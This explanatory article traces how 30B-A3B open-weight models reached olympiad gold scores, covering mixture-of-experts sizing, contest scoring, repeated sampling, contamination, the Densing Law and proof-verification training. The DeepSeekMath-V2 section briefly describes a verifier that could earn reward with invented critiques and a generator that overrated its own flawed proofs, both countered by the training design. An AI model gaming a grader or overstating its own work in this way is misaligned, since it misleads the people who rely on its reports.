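# How fast small open-weight AI models reach olympiad-level mathematics and programming, and what that means for misuse

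## How model size and contest scores are measured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the only open-weight model that had reached gold-medal scores in all three of that year's leading student contests in mathematics and programming. In March 2026, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA did the same with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time (Yang, Liu and colleagues, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026).

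How large this change is depends on how model size and contest scores are measured. "Size" can mean the memory a model occupies or the computing it needs for each word, and for these models the two differ by a factor of ten or more. A gold-medal score can be based on a single answer to each problem or on answers selected from thousands of candidates.

### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time, and for each one it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, which multiply lists of numbers by large tables of other numbers. The numbers in those tables are the parameters, and training adjusts them. A layer usually has an attention part, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately and holds most of the parameters.

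A dense model uses all of its parameters to produce each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, uses all 405 billion. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits the feedforward part into many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them per token. Its size is therefore given as two numbers, the total parameters it stores and the active parameters it uses for one token. The label "671B-A37B" means 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones.

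The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how an earlier DeepSeek model of that same size chooses its experts. Nearly every layer has 256 experts to choose from, plus one shared expert that runs for every token. Each of the 256 has its own list of numbers, learned in training. A small component called the router takes the dot product of that list and the list that currently represents the token, then converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The eight experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores after the router rescales them to sum to 1. Each layer makes its own choice of experts. Because routers tend to overuse a few experts, DeepSeek adjusted a small bias for each expert during training, lowering it if the expert was overloaded and raising it if the expert was idle. The bias affects which experts run but not how much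 their outputs count.

NVIDIA's contest model starts from its general-purpose *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Its router picks 6 of 128 experts, and two shared experts always run. The model has 31.6 billion parameters, of which 3.2 billion are active, or 3.6 billion counting the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. The name "30B-A3B" rounds these figures.

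### What each size costs

The total number of parameters determines how much memory an MoE model needs, because the choice of experts changes with every token and every layer. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for the chance that an expert goes unused when a machine processes a group of tokens together. If the router chose evenly and at random, the chance that a given expert stays idle over *b* tokens would be (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*, where *s* is the number of experts divided by the number active. The same formula applies to tokens written one after another. For Nemotron 3 Nano, *s* is about 21, so the chance would be below 1% after 100 tokens, which is less than a paragraph of text. All the experts therefore have to be kept where the machine can access them quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an early open-weight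 MoE model that needs as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter model and as much computing as a 13-billion-parameter one.

The computation needed for each token depends on the number of active parameters. The model multiplies each one by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated that a model with *N* parameters needs roughly 2*N* operations per token, plus a term for attention that grows with the length of the text. For MoE models, Erdil uses the number of active parameters as *N*. The two models from the opening then compare as follows.

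| | 30B-A3B | 671B-A37B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory at 16 bits per parameter | 60 GB | 1,342 GB | 22 |
| Memory at 8 bits | 30 GB | 671 GB | 22 |
| Memory at 4 bits | 15 GB | 336 GB | 22 |
| Operations per token | 6 billion | 74 billion | 12 |

At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model fits on one gaming graphics card. The larger model's weights alone would fill more than four NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips, which have 80 GB of memory each.

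All the figures in the table are minimums. A running model also needs memory for its record of the text so far, and the attention term is no longer negligible when answers are long. Contest answers are very long. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues measured averages of 84,000 to 120,000 tokens per attempt for four large models on olympiad programming problems.

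Neither total nor active parameter count is a good measure of ability. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with one eleventh of the active parameters but two thirds more total parameters. Any measure of ability per parameter depends on which count is used. One such measure is capability density, the size a reference model would need to match a model's score, divided by that model's actual size.

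The 8-bit and 4-bit rows assume quantisation, which means storing each parameter in fewer than the usual 16 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so current methods give small groups of parameters a shared scaling factor and round each parameter to the nearest available step. The memory saved can be calculated exactly, but the loss in quality has to be measured, and the evidence is mixed. NVIDIA reports minimal loss for Nemotron 3 Nano at 8 bits, and no loss of accuracy at 8 or 4 bits for the larger *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a 120B-A12B model.

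Ficek and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, quantised a 550B-A55B model to 4 bits for a programming olympiad, and its average score from a single attempt fell from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. The 4-bit model generated text 3.7 times as fast, partly because of a separate technique for predicting several tokens at once. With that technique switched off, it still scored only 53.5%, so nearly all of the loss came from quantisation. Perhaps rounding errors matter more over 80,000 tokens of reasoning than over a short answer, though nobody has shown this for the 30B models. A contest score measured at 16 bits may not hold for the 4-bit copy that fits on a home computer.

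### The contests and their marks

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship for school students. According to the IMO, contestants sit two papers on two days, with three problems and four and a half hours for each paper. Every problem asks for a proof and earns 0 to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. About half the contestants receive medals, in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3 for gold, silver and bronze, so about one in twelve wins gold. When Yang and colleagues later ran their model on the 2025 problems, it solved five completely and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points, which met that year's cutoff for gold.

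The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming equivalent and also gives gold to about one contestant in twelve. The 2025 contest had six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants write programs, which are checked for correctness and speed on hidden test cases. Each problem is divided into subtasks with their own points, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs still earns partial credit. A contestant can submit up to 50 programs per problem and sees each one's score, which matters a great deal for AI systems.

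At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The 2025 finals had 12 problems, and a program earned credit only if it passed every hidden test. Teams rank by problems solved, and ties go to the team with less penalty time, which includes 20 minutes for every wrong submission to a problem the team later solves. Only the top four teams win gold, and in 2025 the fourth had solved nine problems. AI developers usually compare only the number of problems solved. Yang and colleagues generated up to 1,000 programs per problem and submitted those that passed an initial filter, which would have brought a human team heavy time penalties.

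Because all three contests award medals by rank, the score needed for gold changes from year to year with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the contestants. The IOI cutoff was 438.3 points out of 600 in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, so a score of 400 would have missed gold in 2025 but won it in 2026. Yang and colleagues' model passed the 2025 cutoff by less than one point, with a score of 439.28. "Gold" for an AI system means that its score passed the human cutoff, usually in a run the organisers did not supervise. Points are a better basis than medals for comparing systems.

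Olympiads supply few problems, so developers also report results on larger or easier sets. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a qualifying round for the US olympiad. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes the 2025 edition as two sets of 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program can mark these by exact match. The test no longer separates strong models. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the general-purpose Nemotron 3 Nano scored 89.1% on it and the contest-trained model 92.4%, while the top 1% of human participants score about 84%.

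A correct final answer is also much weaker evidence of mathematical ability than a proof. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new contests throughout 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 91% on four contests that ask only for final answers, but it averaged 16 points out of 42 on the proofs of the 2025 IMO, below the 19 needed for bronze.

IMO-ProofBench has 60 proof problems in the style of the IMO, half of them "basic" and half "advanced". Proofs need a grader, and experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model. Yang and colleagues compared such a grader with human experts. On the advanced half, a large DeepSeek model scored 73.8% when they averaged 64 machine gradings, but 61.9% when human experts graded it. They then adopted a harsher rule, under which a proof scores zero if any of its gradings is zero, and the model's score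 fell to 57.7%. The same proofs can therefore receive ProofBench scores more than ten points apart, depending on the grader or the scoring rule.

For programming, LiveCodeBench collects problems from the practice sites AtCoder and LeetCode and checks programs against test cases. The version 6 set that Yang and colleagues used has 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025. LiveCodeBench Pro draws mainly on top-level contests and sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard. The scores by difficulty matter more than the overall score. On problems from the second quarter of 2025, NVIDIA's 30B-A3B contest model solved 87.0% of the easy ones, 27.6% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

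### One attempt or many

Language models choose each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves with a single sampled answer. Evaluators estimate it by averaging over repeated attempts. Balunovic and colleagues use four per problem, and Yang and colleagues use 64 on the AIME. With fewer attempts, a small difference between two scores is more likely to be due to chance. Four attempts at each of 30 problems give 120 answers, and by the formula Balunovic and colleagues use, a score of 90% then has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

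Score@k is the counterpart for contests with partial credit. Ficek and colleagues compute it by taking *k* sampled programs, keeping the best result on each subtask, and adding those results up. If one program solves the first two subtasks and another solves only the third, the total includes all three. On the 2025 IOI problems, the general-purpose Nemotron 3 Nano scored 130 points at Score@1 and 272 at Score@200. The second score would not be a legal contest result, because it draws on 200 programs and the IOI accepts only 50 submissions.

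Generating many answers and choosing among them is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computing on a question after training has finished. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so at least one succeeds about 92% of the time.

The model still has to find a right answer among the 50. Two or three are right on average, and picking one at random brings the success rate back to 5%. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would pass about 2.25 right answers and 4.75 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would be right only about a third of the time.

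Contests differ in how much feedback they give. At the IOI, the official judge scores each of the 50 submissions, so a model doesn't have to judge the programs it submits. At the IMO, a contestant hands in one solution and gets no feedback until it is marked, so a model must judge its own proofs. Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per IMO problem and choose one through a knockout tournament that the model judged itself. After looking at a sample of the raw proofs, one of their human graders estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without this selection. Later systems use a generate-verify-refine loop, in which the model also rewrites its best proofs using its own criticisms.

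Repeated attempts help only on problems that a model can sometimes solve, and an average score doesn't show how many of those there are. A model with a Pass@1 of 5% might solve every problem one time in twenty, or it might always solve one problem in twenty and never solve the rest. Fifty attempts per problem would raise the first model's score to 92% and leave the second's at 5%.

For the IOI, Yang and colleagues allowed a 30B-A3B model up to 50 rounds of 40 candidate programs on each subtask, or 2,000 in all. The model uses 6 billion operations per token, compared with 74 billion for the 671B-A37B model, so 2,000 programs take as much computing as about 160 attempts of the same length by the larger model. A 30B-A3B model that wins gold this way still needs little memory, but it needs a lot of computing.

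### Contamination

All of these scores are reliable only if the problems are new to the model. When test problems or their solutions appear in the training data, a model can reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. It can also happen indirectly, if developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on a particular test.

Balunovic and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by comparing models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, using human results to correct for differences in difficulty. Many models did better on the 2024 edition than the human scores would predict, often by 10 to 20 percentage points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did better by about 40. New contests can be contaminated too. The same team found 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 online in similar form, though these were mostly the easier ones. In *Beyond Benchmarks*,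 a 2026 paper on the same project, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues report that they have retired all their contest benchmarks because models had come too close to full marks and because of concerns about contamination.

Developers can remove known test problems from their training data, as Ficek and colleagues did for the 2025 IOI and ICPC. These filters catch copies and near-copies, but outsiders cannot easily check the filtering. Dates are stronger evidence that a model had not seen the problems. For the 2026 IOI, the same team ran its system during the contest, before the organisers released the problems publicly, so there were no public copies to filter out. The small models that reached gold scores on the 2025 contests came out in 2026, months after the problems and solutions went online.

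## 2023 to 2025: models shrink, but only the largest win gold

Before 2026, two sets of evidence about how capable small models could become were hard to reconcile. On standard benchmarks, developers kept matching the previous year's models with new ones that had a fraction of the parameters. By the end of 2024, researchers had estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given score was halving about every three months. In contests, however, the published gold-medal scores of 2025 came from the flagship models of large companies and from open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters.

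### The Densing Law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced capability density, the ratio of a model's effective size to its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's benchmark score, with all reference models trained the same way. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

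Nobody has trained a reference model of every size, so the effective size has to be estimated from a fitted curve. Small reference models mostly score no better than random guessing on hard benchmarks, so fitting scores directly to size doesn't work. The team instead used an intermediate quantity, loss, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to the correct text. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, even while their scores are still at chance.

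They began by training six models, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, each on 10 to 60 tokens of text per parameter. They measured each model's loss on worked answers to the benchmark questions, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write out the reasoning steps. To these measurements they fitted

*L* = *aN*^(−α) + *bD*^(−β)

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The fit determines the other four values. More parameters and more training text each lower the loss, with diminishing returns.

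The next step connects loss to score. It needs models that are good enough to score above chance, so the team turned to its own MiniCPM-3 series, with sizes from 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, and included half-trained versions. It fitted an S-shaped curve,

*S* = *c* / (1 + e^(−γ(*L* − *l*))) + *d*

where *S* is the score and *c*, γ, *l* and *d* are constants. The curve is flat at high loss, where models guess, steep in the middle, and flat again near the maximum score. The team fitted it on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and found that it predicted the scores of two much larger ones well.

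To find a model's effective size, they run both formulas backwards. The score gives a loss, and the loss gives the size that a reference model would need if it had trained on a fixed amount of text, *D*₀, which they set at 1 trillion tokens:

effective size = ((*L* − *bD*₀^(−β)) / *a*)^(−1/α)

They applied this to 29 open-weight models from Meta's Llama 1, released in February 2023, onwards. The scores came from five benchmarks: MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, BBH for logic, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for short programs. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The last step was to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density at each date,

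ln(ρ_max) = *At* + *B*

with *t* in days since the release of Llama 1. The slope *A* came out at about 0.0073, so the highest density doubled every ln(2)/0.0073 days, or about 95. The paper's summary rounds the slope to 0.007 and gives the doubling time as 3.3 months. A later journal version covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, an announcement by the lead researchers' institution.

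Two models in the paper, Mistral-7B and MiniCPM-2.4B, were released 127 days apart, on 27 September 2023 and 1 February 2024. Over that time, a slope of 0.0073 per day raises the maximum density by a factor of e^0.93, or about 2.5, so a new model should have needed about 2.8 billion parameters to match Mistral-7B. MiniCPM matched it with 2.4 billion, slightly ahead of the trend.

The same calculation can estimate how long a 30-billion-parameter model would take to match Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open-weight models when the paper appeared. That is a 13.5-fold reduction in size, or 3.75 halvings, which would take a little over a year at 3.3 months each. It might take less, because the rule applies to the densest models and Llama 3.1 405B was not among them. Xiao and colleagues attribute its lower density to the difficulty of fully optimising the training of very large models.

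They credit most of the growth in density to more and better training text. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Compressing an existing large model worked less well. Of the small models they examined that developers had made by pruning or distilling larger ones, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent. They suspect the others had too little training after compression.

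Faster chips contribute little by comparison. The computing power available at a given price doubles about every 2.1 years. With both trends combined, the effective size of the largest model that a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days, only slightly faster than with density growth alone. If the trend held, most of what a home computer gained each year would come from downloading new models, without new hardware.

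### Weak points of the estimate

The law covers only base models, which have been trained on a large text corpus but have had no post-training. Xiao and colleagues excluded post-trained models because fine-tuning data may contain examples close to the test questions, and because post-training methods vary so much that they would obscure the quality of the underlying model. But olympiad scores depend heavily on post-training and on long reasoning at test time, so the law can't forecast when a model of a given size will win a medal. For reasoning models, Xiao and colleagues suggest that a better measure would divide by the computing spent on an answer instead of by the number of parameters.

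Even for base models, the growth rate changes with the choice of benchmarks and reference models, according to a footnote in the paper. The largest of the six models used to fit the loss curve had 0.8 billion parameters, so an effective size of 12 billion extrapolates to more than ten times that size. The formula also breaks down for very good models. As *L* approaches *bD*₀^(−β), the effective size goes to infinity, because no reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens could reach that loss at any size. Near the maximum score, where the S-curve flattens, a difference of a point or two between models becomes a large difference in effective size.

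The trend line also follows only the densest model at each date, so a handful of models, some of them from the team that drew the line, determine its slope. All five benchmarks were public, and the paper acknowledges that developers sometimes over-optimise for them. If that became more common between 2023 and 2025, some of the measured growth in density comes from contamination. The rate has also changed before. On MMLU alone, the doubling time fell from 144 days before the release of ChatGPT to 95 days afterwards (slopes of 0.0048 and 0.0073).

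The weakness that matters most for the 2026 models is that the formula contains a single *N*, and the paper doesn't discuss whether this should be the total or the active parameters of an MoE model. Going from 671 billion total parameters to 30 billion takes 4.5 halvings, or about 15 months at the published rate. Going from 37 billion active parameters to 3 billion takes 3.6 halvings, or 12 months. (The two gold-medal models of those sizes actually appeared less than four months apart.)

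The curves could be re-fitted for MoE models, but Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues point out in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* that the constants in such fits shift whenever the architecture or the training data changes. Using active rather than total parameters for *N* can even create a trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found no growth over time in models' factual knowledge per total parameter, but an apparent increase per active parameter.

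The Densing Law is reasonable evidence that base models of a fixed size improved quickly between 2023 and 2025. The precise figure of 3.3 months is much less certain, and knowledge quizzes and short programs don't test whether a model can write an olympiad proof.

### July 2025: gold from unreleased models

In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, came close to gold at the IMO. They solved four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step, and the systems then ran for two to three days.

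A year later the company entered a version of its general language model Gemini. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, finishing within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions. It solved five problems completely and scored 35 out of 42. The model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. Google had also trained it further with reinforcement learning on proofs and given it a collection of high-quality solutions and some general advice on approaching IMO problems. The olympiad's coordinators graded the answers but did not examine the system.

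OpenAI announced the same score two days before Google. As Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI had not entered the contest. It ran an experimental model on the published problems, under contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access. According to the commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI described the model as general-purpose, with no methods specific to the IMO. Neither model was available to the public, and OpenAI said it would not release its own for many months.

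The scores were less of an advance than they looked. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Both models solved the five problems rated between 5 and 25, but neither found even the correct final answer to the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or lower. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, but the 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so the results don't show whether the new models could match it.

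Epoch AI concluded that the real achievement was reliability, since each model had to produce five complete proofs without a logical gap. This also applies to later results on the same problems, because a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO required fully correct solutions to the five easy-to-medium problems and no progress on the hard one.

Models that the public could use were far less reliable. For MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues had human judges grade six of them on the same problems. GPT-5 had the highest average, 16 points out of 42 (38%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 13.3. The other four averaged 7 or less. DeepSeek-R1-0528, another model with hundreds of billions of parameters, was the only open-weight model in the test and averaged 2.9.

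Scores on individual problems suggest that the better models already had much of the necessary ability. GPT-5 averaged 6.8 out of 7 on problem 5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 5.0 on problem 3. But the judges also found proofs that cited nonexistent theorems, and answers with almost no argument. The models could find the main ideas of some proofs but could not reliably distinguish a finished proof from a flawed one.

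### The generate-verify-refine loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, showed how much of this gap better use of existing models could close. They did no training at all. Their method is a fixed sequence of requests to one model:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions to value rigour over reaching an answer and to admit it if the solution is incomplete.
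2. It reviews and improves its own draft.
3. Under a different set of instructions, it acts as a verifier. It checks the solution step by step and writes a report that sorts problems into critical errors and gaps in justification.
4. It may then review the report and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution in light of the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The loop ends when a solution passes verification five times, or when serious errors keep coming back and the system rejects it.

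The second step matters because models can reason for only so long in one go. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens, and it used nearly all of them on the first draft of almost every problem. Asking it to review the draft gave it another 32,768. Repeated checking compensates for an unreliable verifier. If a verifier misses a given error 20% of the time and its checks are independent, all five checks will miss the error only about 0.03% of the time. Checks by the same model are not independent, so the true figure is higher.

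With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six IMO problems. When the models only chose the best of 32 attempts, they earned 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the available points, according to the MathArena baselines that Huang and Yang quote. The MathArena paper itself gives Grok 4 only 5 points, or 12%. Solutions to the problems were already public when Huang and Yang did their work, and Epoch AI noted at the time that nobody had independently verified their result.

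MathArena provided stronger evidence by running Huang and Yang's published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. The model scored 94.5% with the loop, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Without the loop, it scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. The problems were new and the evaluators were independent, so most of the improvement must have come from the loop.

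The loop still depends on a model that can find faults in proofs. Most models had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. This method doesn't reward sound arguments, and it can't be used on problems that ask only for a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs and then to write them.

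They started with 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of contests. An existing model wrote proofs, and mathematicians graded a sample, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a proof that was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal flaw. The team then trained a verifier to critique and grade proofs. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is the verifier's grade and *s* the expert's.

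Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof a 0 earned full marks even if it invented the errors in its critique. To prevent this, the team trained a meta-verifier, which reads a critique and judges whether the errors it lists are real and justify the grade. The verifier's reward became its score for grading accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so an accurate grade with an invented justification earned little. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

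Next, the verifier supplied the reward for training a proof generator. The team noticed that when a generator graded its own proof in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore had the generator write a proof followed by a self-assessment, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

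If the meta-verifier finds nothing wrong with the self-assessment, a correct proof that the generator rates as correct receives the full reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the generator rates it as worthless, and nothing if the generator rates it as perfect. The scheme therefore rewards accurate self-assessment, and the best strategy is to find and fix as many errors as possible before answering.

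As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler, and the verifier needed new graded examples. To produce these without human experts, the team had the verifier critique each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every critique that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no critique found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human grading.

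The finished model is both generator and verifier. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and grades and critiques each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average grades, pairs each with eight of its critiques, and writes a new version for every pair, which makes 512 new proofs per round. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. A search that ran for all 16 rounds would produce more than 8,000 proofs and over half a million critiques.

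With this search, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs in both cases. Like every other system that year, the model failed the hardest IMO problem, but Shao and colleagues report that it usually identified the real faults in the proofs it couldn't complete.

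The method behind this result is public and doesn't depend on model size. NVIDIA later used a search modelled on it to reach the gold threshold at the 2026 IMO with a 550B-A55B model (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*). But in 2025 the only models with a gold-medal score from such a loop were very large or of undisclosed size, and a smaller model might have been too weak a verifier for the loop to work.

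### DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale

In December 2025, DeepSeek combined this proof training with programming in one open-weight 671B-A37B model. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two versions. The standard version is a general assistant whose training penalised long answers to keep it cheap to run. DeepSeek trained the experimental version, Speciale, only on reasoning tasks, with a weaker length penalty, and used DeepSeekMath-V2's data and reward method for proofs.

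DeepSeek had also spent an unusual amount on post-training. The reinforcement learning for V3.2 cost more than 10% as much as the original pre-training, and the company argued that open-weight models had lagged on hard tasks partly because their developers invested too little in post-training.

| 2025 contest | Speciale's score | Human gold cutoff | How the model produced its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
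| IMO | 35 of 42 | 35 | Generate-verify-refine loop |
| IOI | 492 of 600 | 438.3 | 500 programs per problem, 50 submitted |
| ICPC World Finals | 10 of 12 problems | 9 problems | 32 programs per problem, then a filter |

According to DeepSeek, these scores would have placed tenth at the IOI and second at the ICPC finals. The IMO score matched Google's and OpenAI's, with five full solutions and no points on the sixth problem. At the ICPC, the model made only four wrong submissions on the ten problems it solved.

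For each IOI problem, DeepSeek sampled 500 programs and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement or were too long. A second model then removed answers in which Speciale had written that it could not solve the problem. From the rest, DeepSeek submitted the 50 with the longest reasoning. Length is a crude sign of quality, but the method cleared the gold cutoff by more than 50 points. Speciale used no tools or internet access in any of the contests.

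On problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, Speciale averaged 77,000 tokens of text per answer, compared with 22,000 for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had almost the same rating. If its IOI answers were about as long, the 3,000 programs for the six problems would have taken roughly 230 million tokens. DeepSeek listed this inefficiency as a limitation, along with narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models.

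DeepSeek ran these tests itself, months after the contests, so the dates alone do not rule out contamination. Anyone could now download a model with gold-medal scores in all three contests, but few people had the hardware to run it.

### Small open models in 2025

Small open-weight models were already close to the best models on questions with a short final answer. Balunovic and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight OpenAI models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, on four answer-only contests from the first half of 2025: the AIME and tournaments run by students at Harvard and MIT (HMMT), Brown (BRUMO) and Carnegie Mellon (CMIMC). The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

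| | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 90.0 | 91.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.0 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 85.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 91.7 | 90.0 | 95.8 | 75.6 | 88.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 89.2 | 75.0 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 58.1 | 79.5 |

The two gpt-oss models differ by less than one point on the AIME but by 15 on HMMT. The larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance. To see how much such scores vary, the MathArena team drew 100 answers per HMMT problem from several models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and split them into 25 separate estimates for each model, which clustered tightly. However, all four contests took place before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, so contamination could have raised both models' scores.

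These averages did not carry over to proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average was about the same as gpt-oss-20b's, had earned less than a third of the points on the IMO. MathArena did not run gpt-oss-20b or any other small open-weight model on the IMO, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored only 2.9 points, so there was little reason to expect a medal from a model a fraction of its size.

The gap is easier to measure in programming. Speciale scored 492 points on the 2025 IOI problems, while Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA released at the end of 2025, scored only 272, even with the best parts of 200 programs combined.

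## March to May 2026: two models with 3 billion active parameters reach gold scores in mathematics

In March 2026, NVIDIA published Nemotron-Cascade 2, a 30B-A3B model that starts from the same pre-trained network as Nemotron 3 Nano. In May, *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presented SU-01, a 30B-A3B model from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both models scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems, the same score that Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had reported in 2025.

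Each team started with an existing small model, fine-tuned it on solutions generated by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, improved it with reinforcement learning, and then let it search for a long time on every problem. The developer trains the model only once, but a user has to run the search again for each new problem. The more the score depended on that search, the less a downloaded copy can do with a single answer.

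### Nemotron-Cascade 2: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict worked solutions token by token. For problems with a final answer, Yang and colleagues collected 4.4 million solutions from larger open-weight models. Speciale produced 1.9 million of them, the standard DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 1.8 million that use Python for calculations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b produced the rest.

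For proofs, the team took 98,000 problems from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for contest mathematics. Speciale generated about 410,000 proofs and 400,000 assessments of proofs. The small model was therefore trained on checking proofs about as much as on writing them, and it needs both skills for a generate-verify-refine loop.

By Li and colleagues' count, NVIDIA used about 26.6 million training examples, including mathematics, programming, science, conversation and software engineering. Training ran for 33,000 steps, each on 64 sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, or about 550 billion tokens altogether. That is more than a third as much text as Meta used to train Llama 1 from scratch.

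The next phase was reinforcement learning. In most stages the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward *r*. Training then uses the advantage of each answer,

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

to make the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. Every token in an answer receives the same value of *A*, whether it belongs to the key idea or to a mistake.

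Training on one skill can damage another. NVIDIA's "cascade" handles this by training mostly one domain at a time, in an order that limits the damage:

1. Following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit (about 180 steps).
2. Multiple-choice science questions, tool use and structured output, trained together because they didn't interfere with one another (about 70 steps).
3. On-policy distillation, which restores skills that the earlier stages weakened (about 50 steps).
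4. Human preferences about style and helpfulness (about 25 steps).
5. Questions about long documents (about 30 steps).
6. Contest programming, on 3,500 problems left after the team removed those that gpt-oss-120b always solved (22 steps).
7. Software engineering.

Instruction-following training comes first because it makes answers less appealing to human readers, and the later preference training repairs this without much harm to instruction-following. No stage trains only on mathematics, and some stages can make the model worse at it by shortening its reasoning. The team repairs that loss in the third stage.

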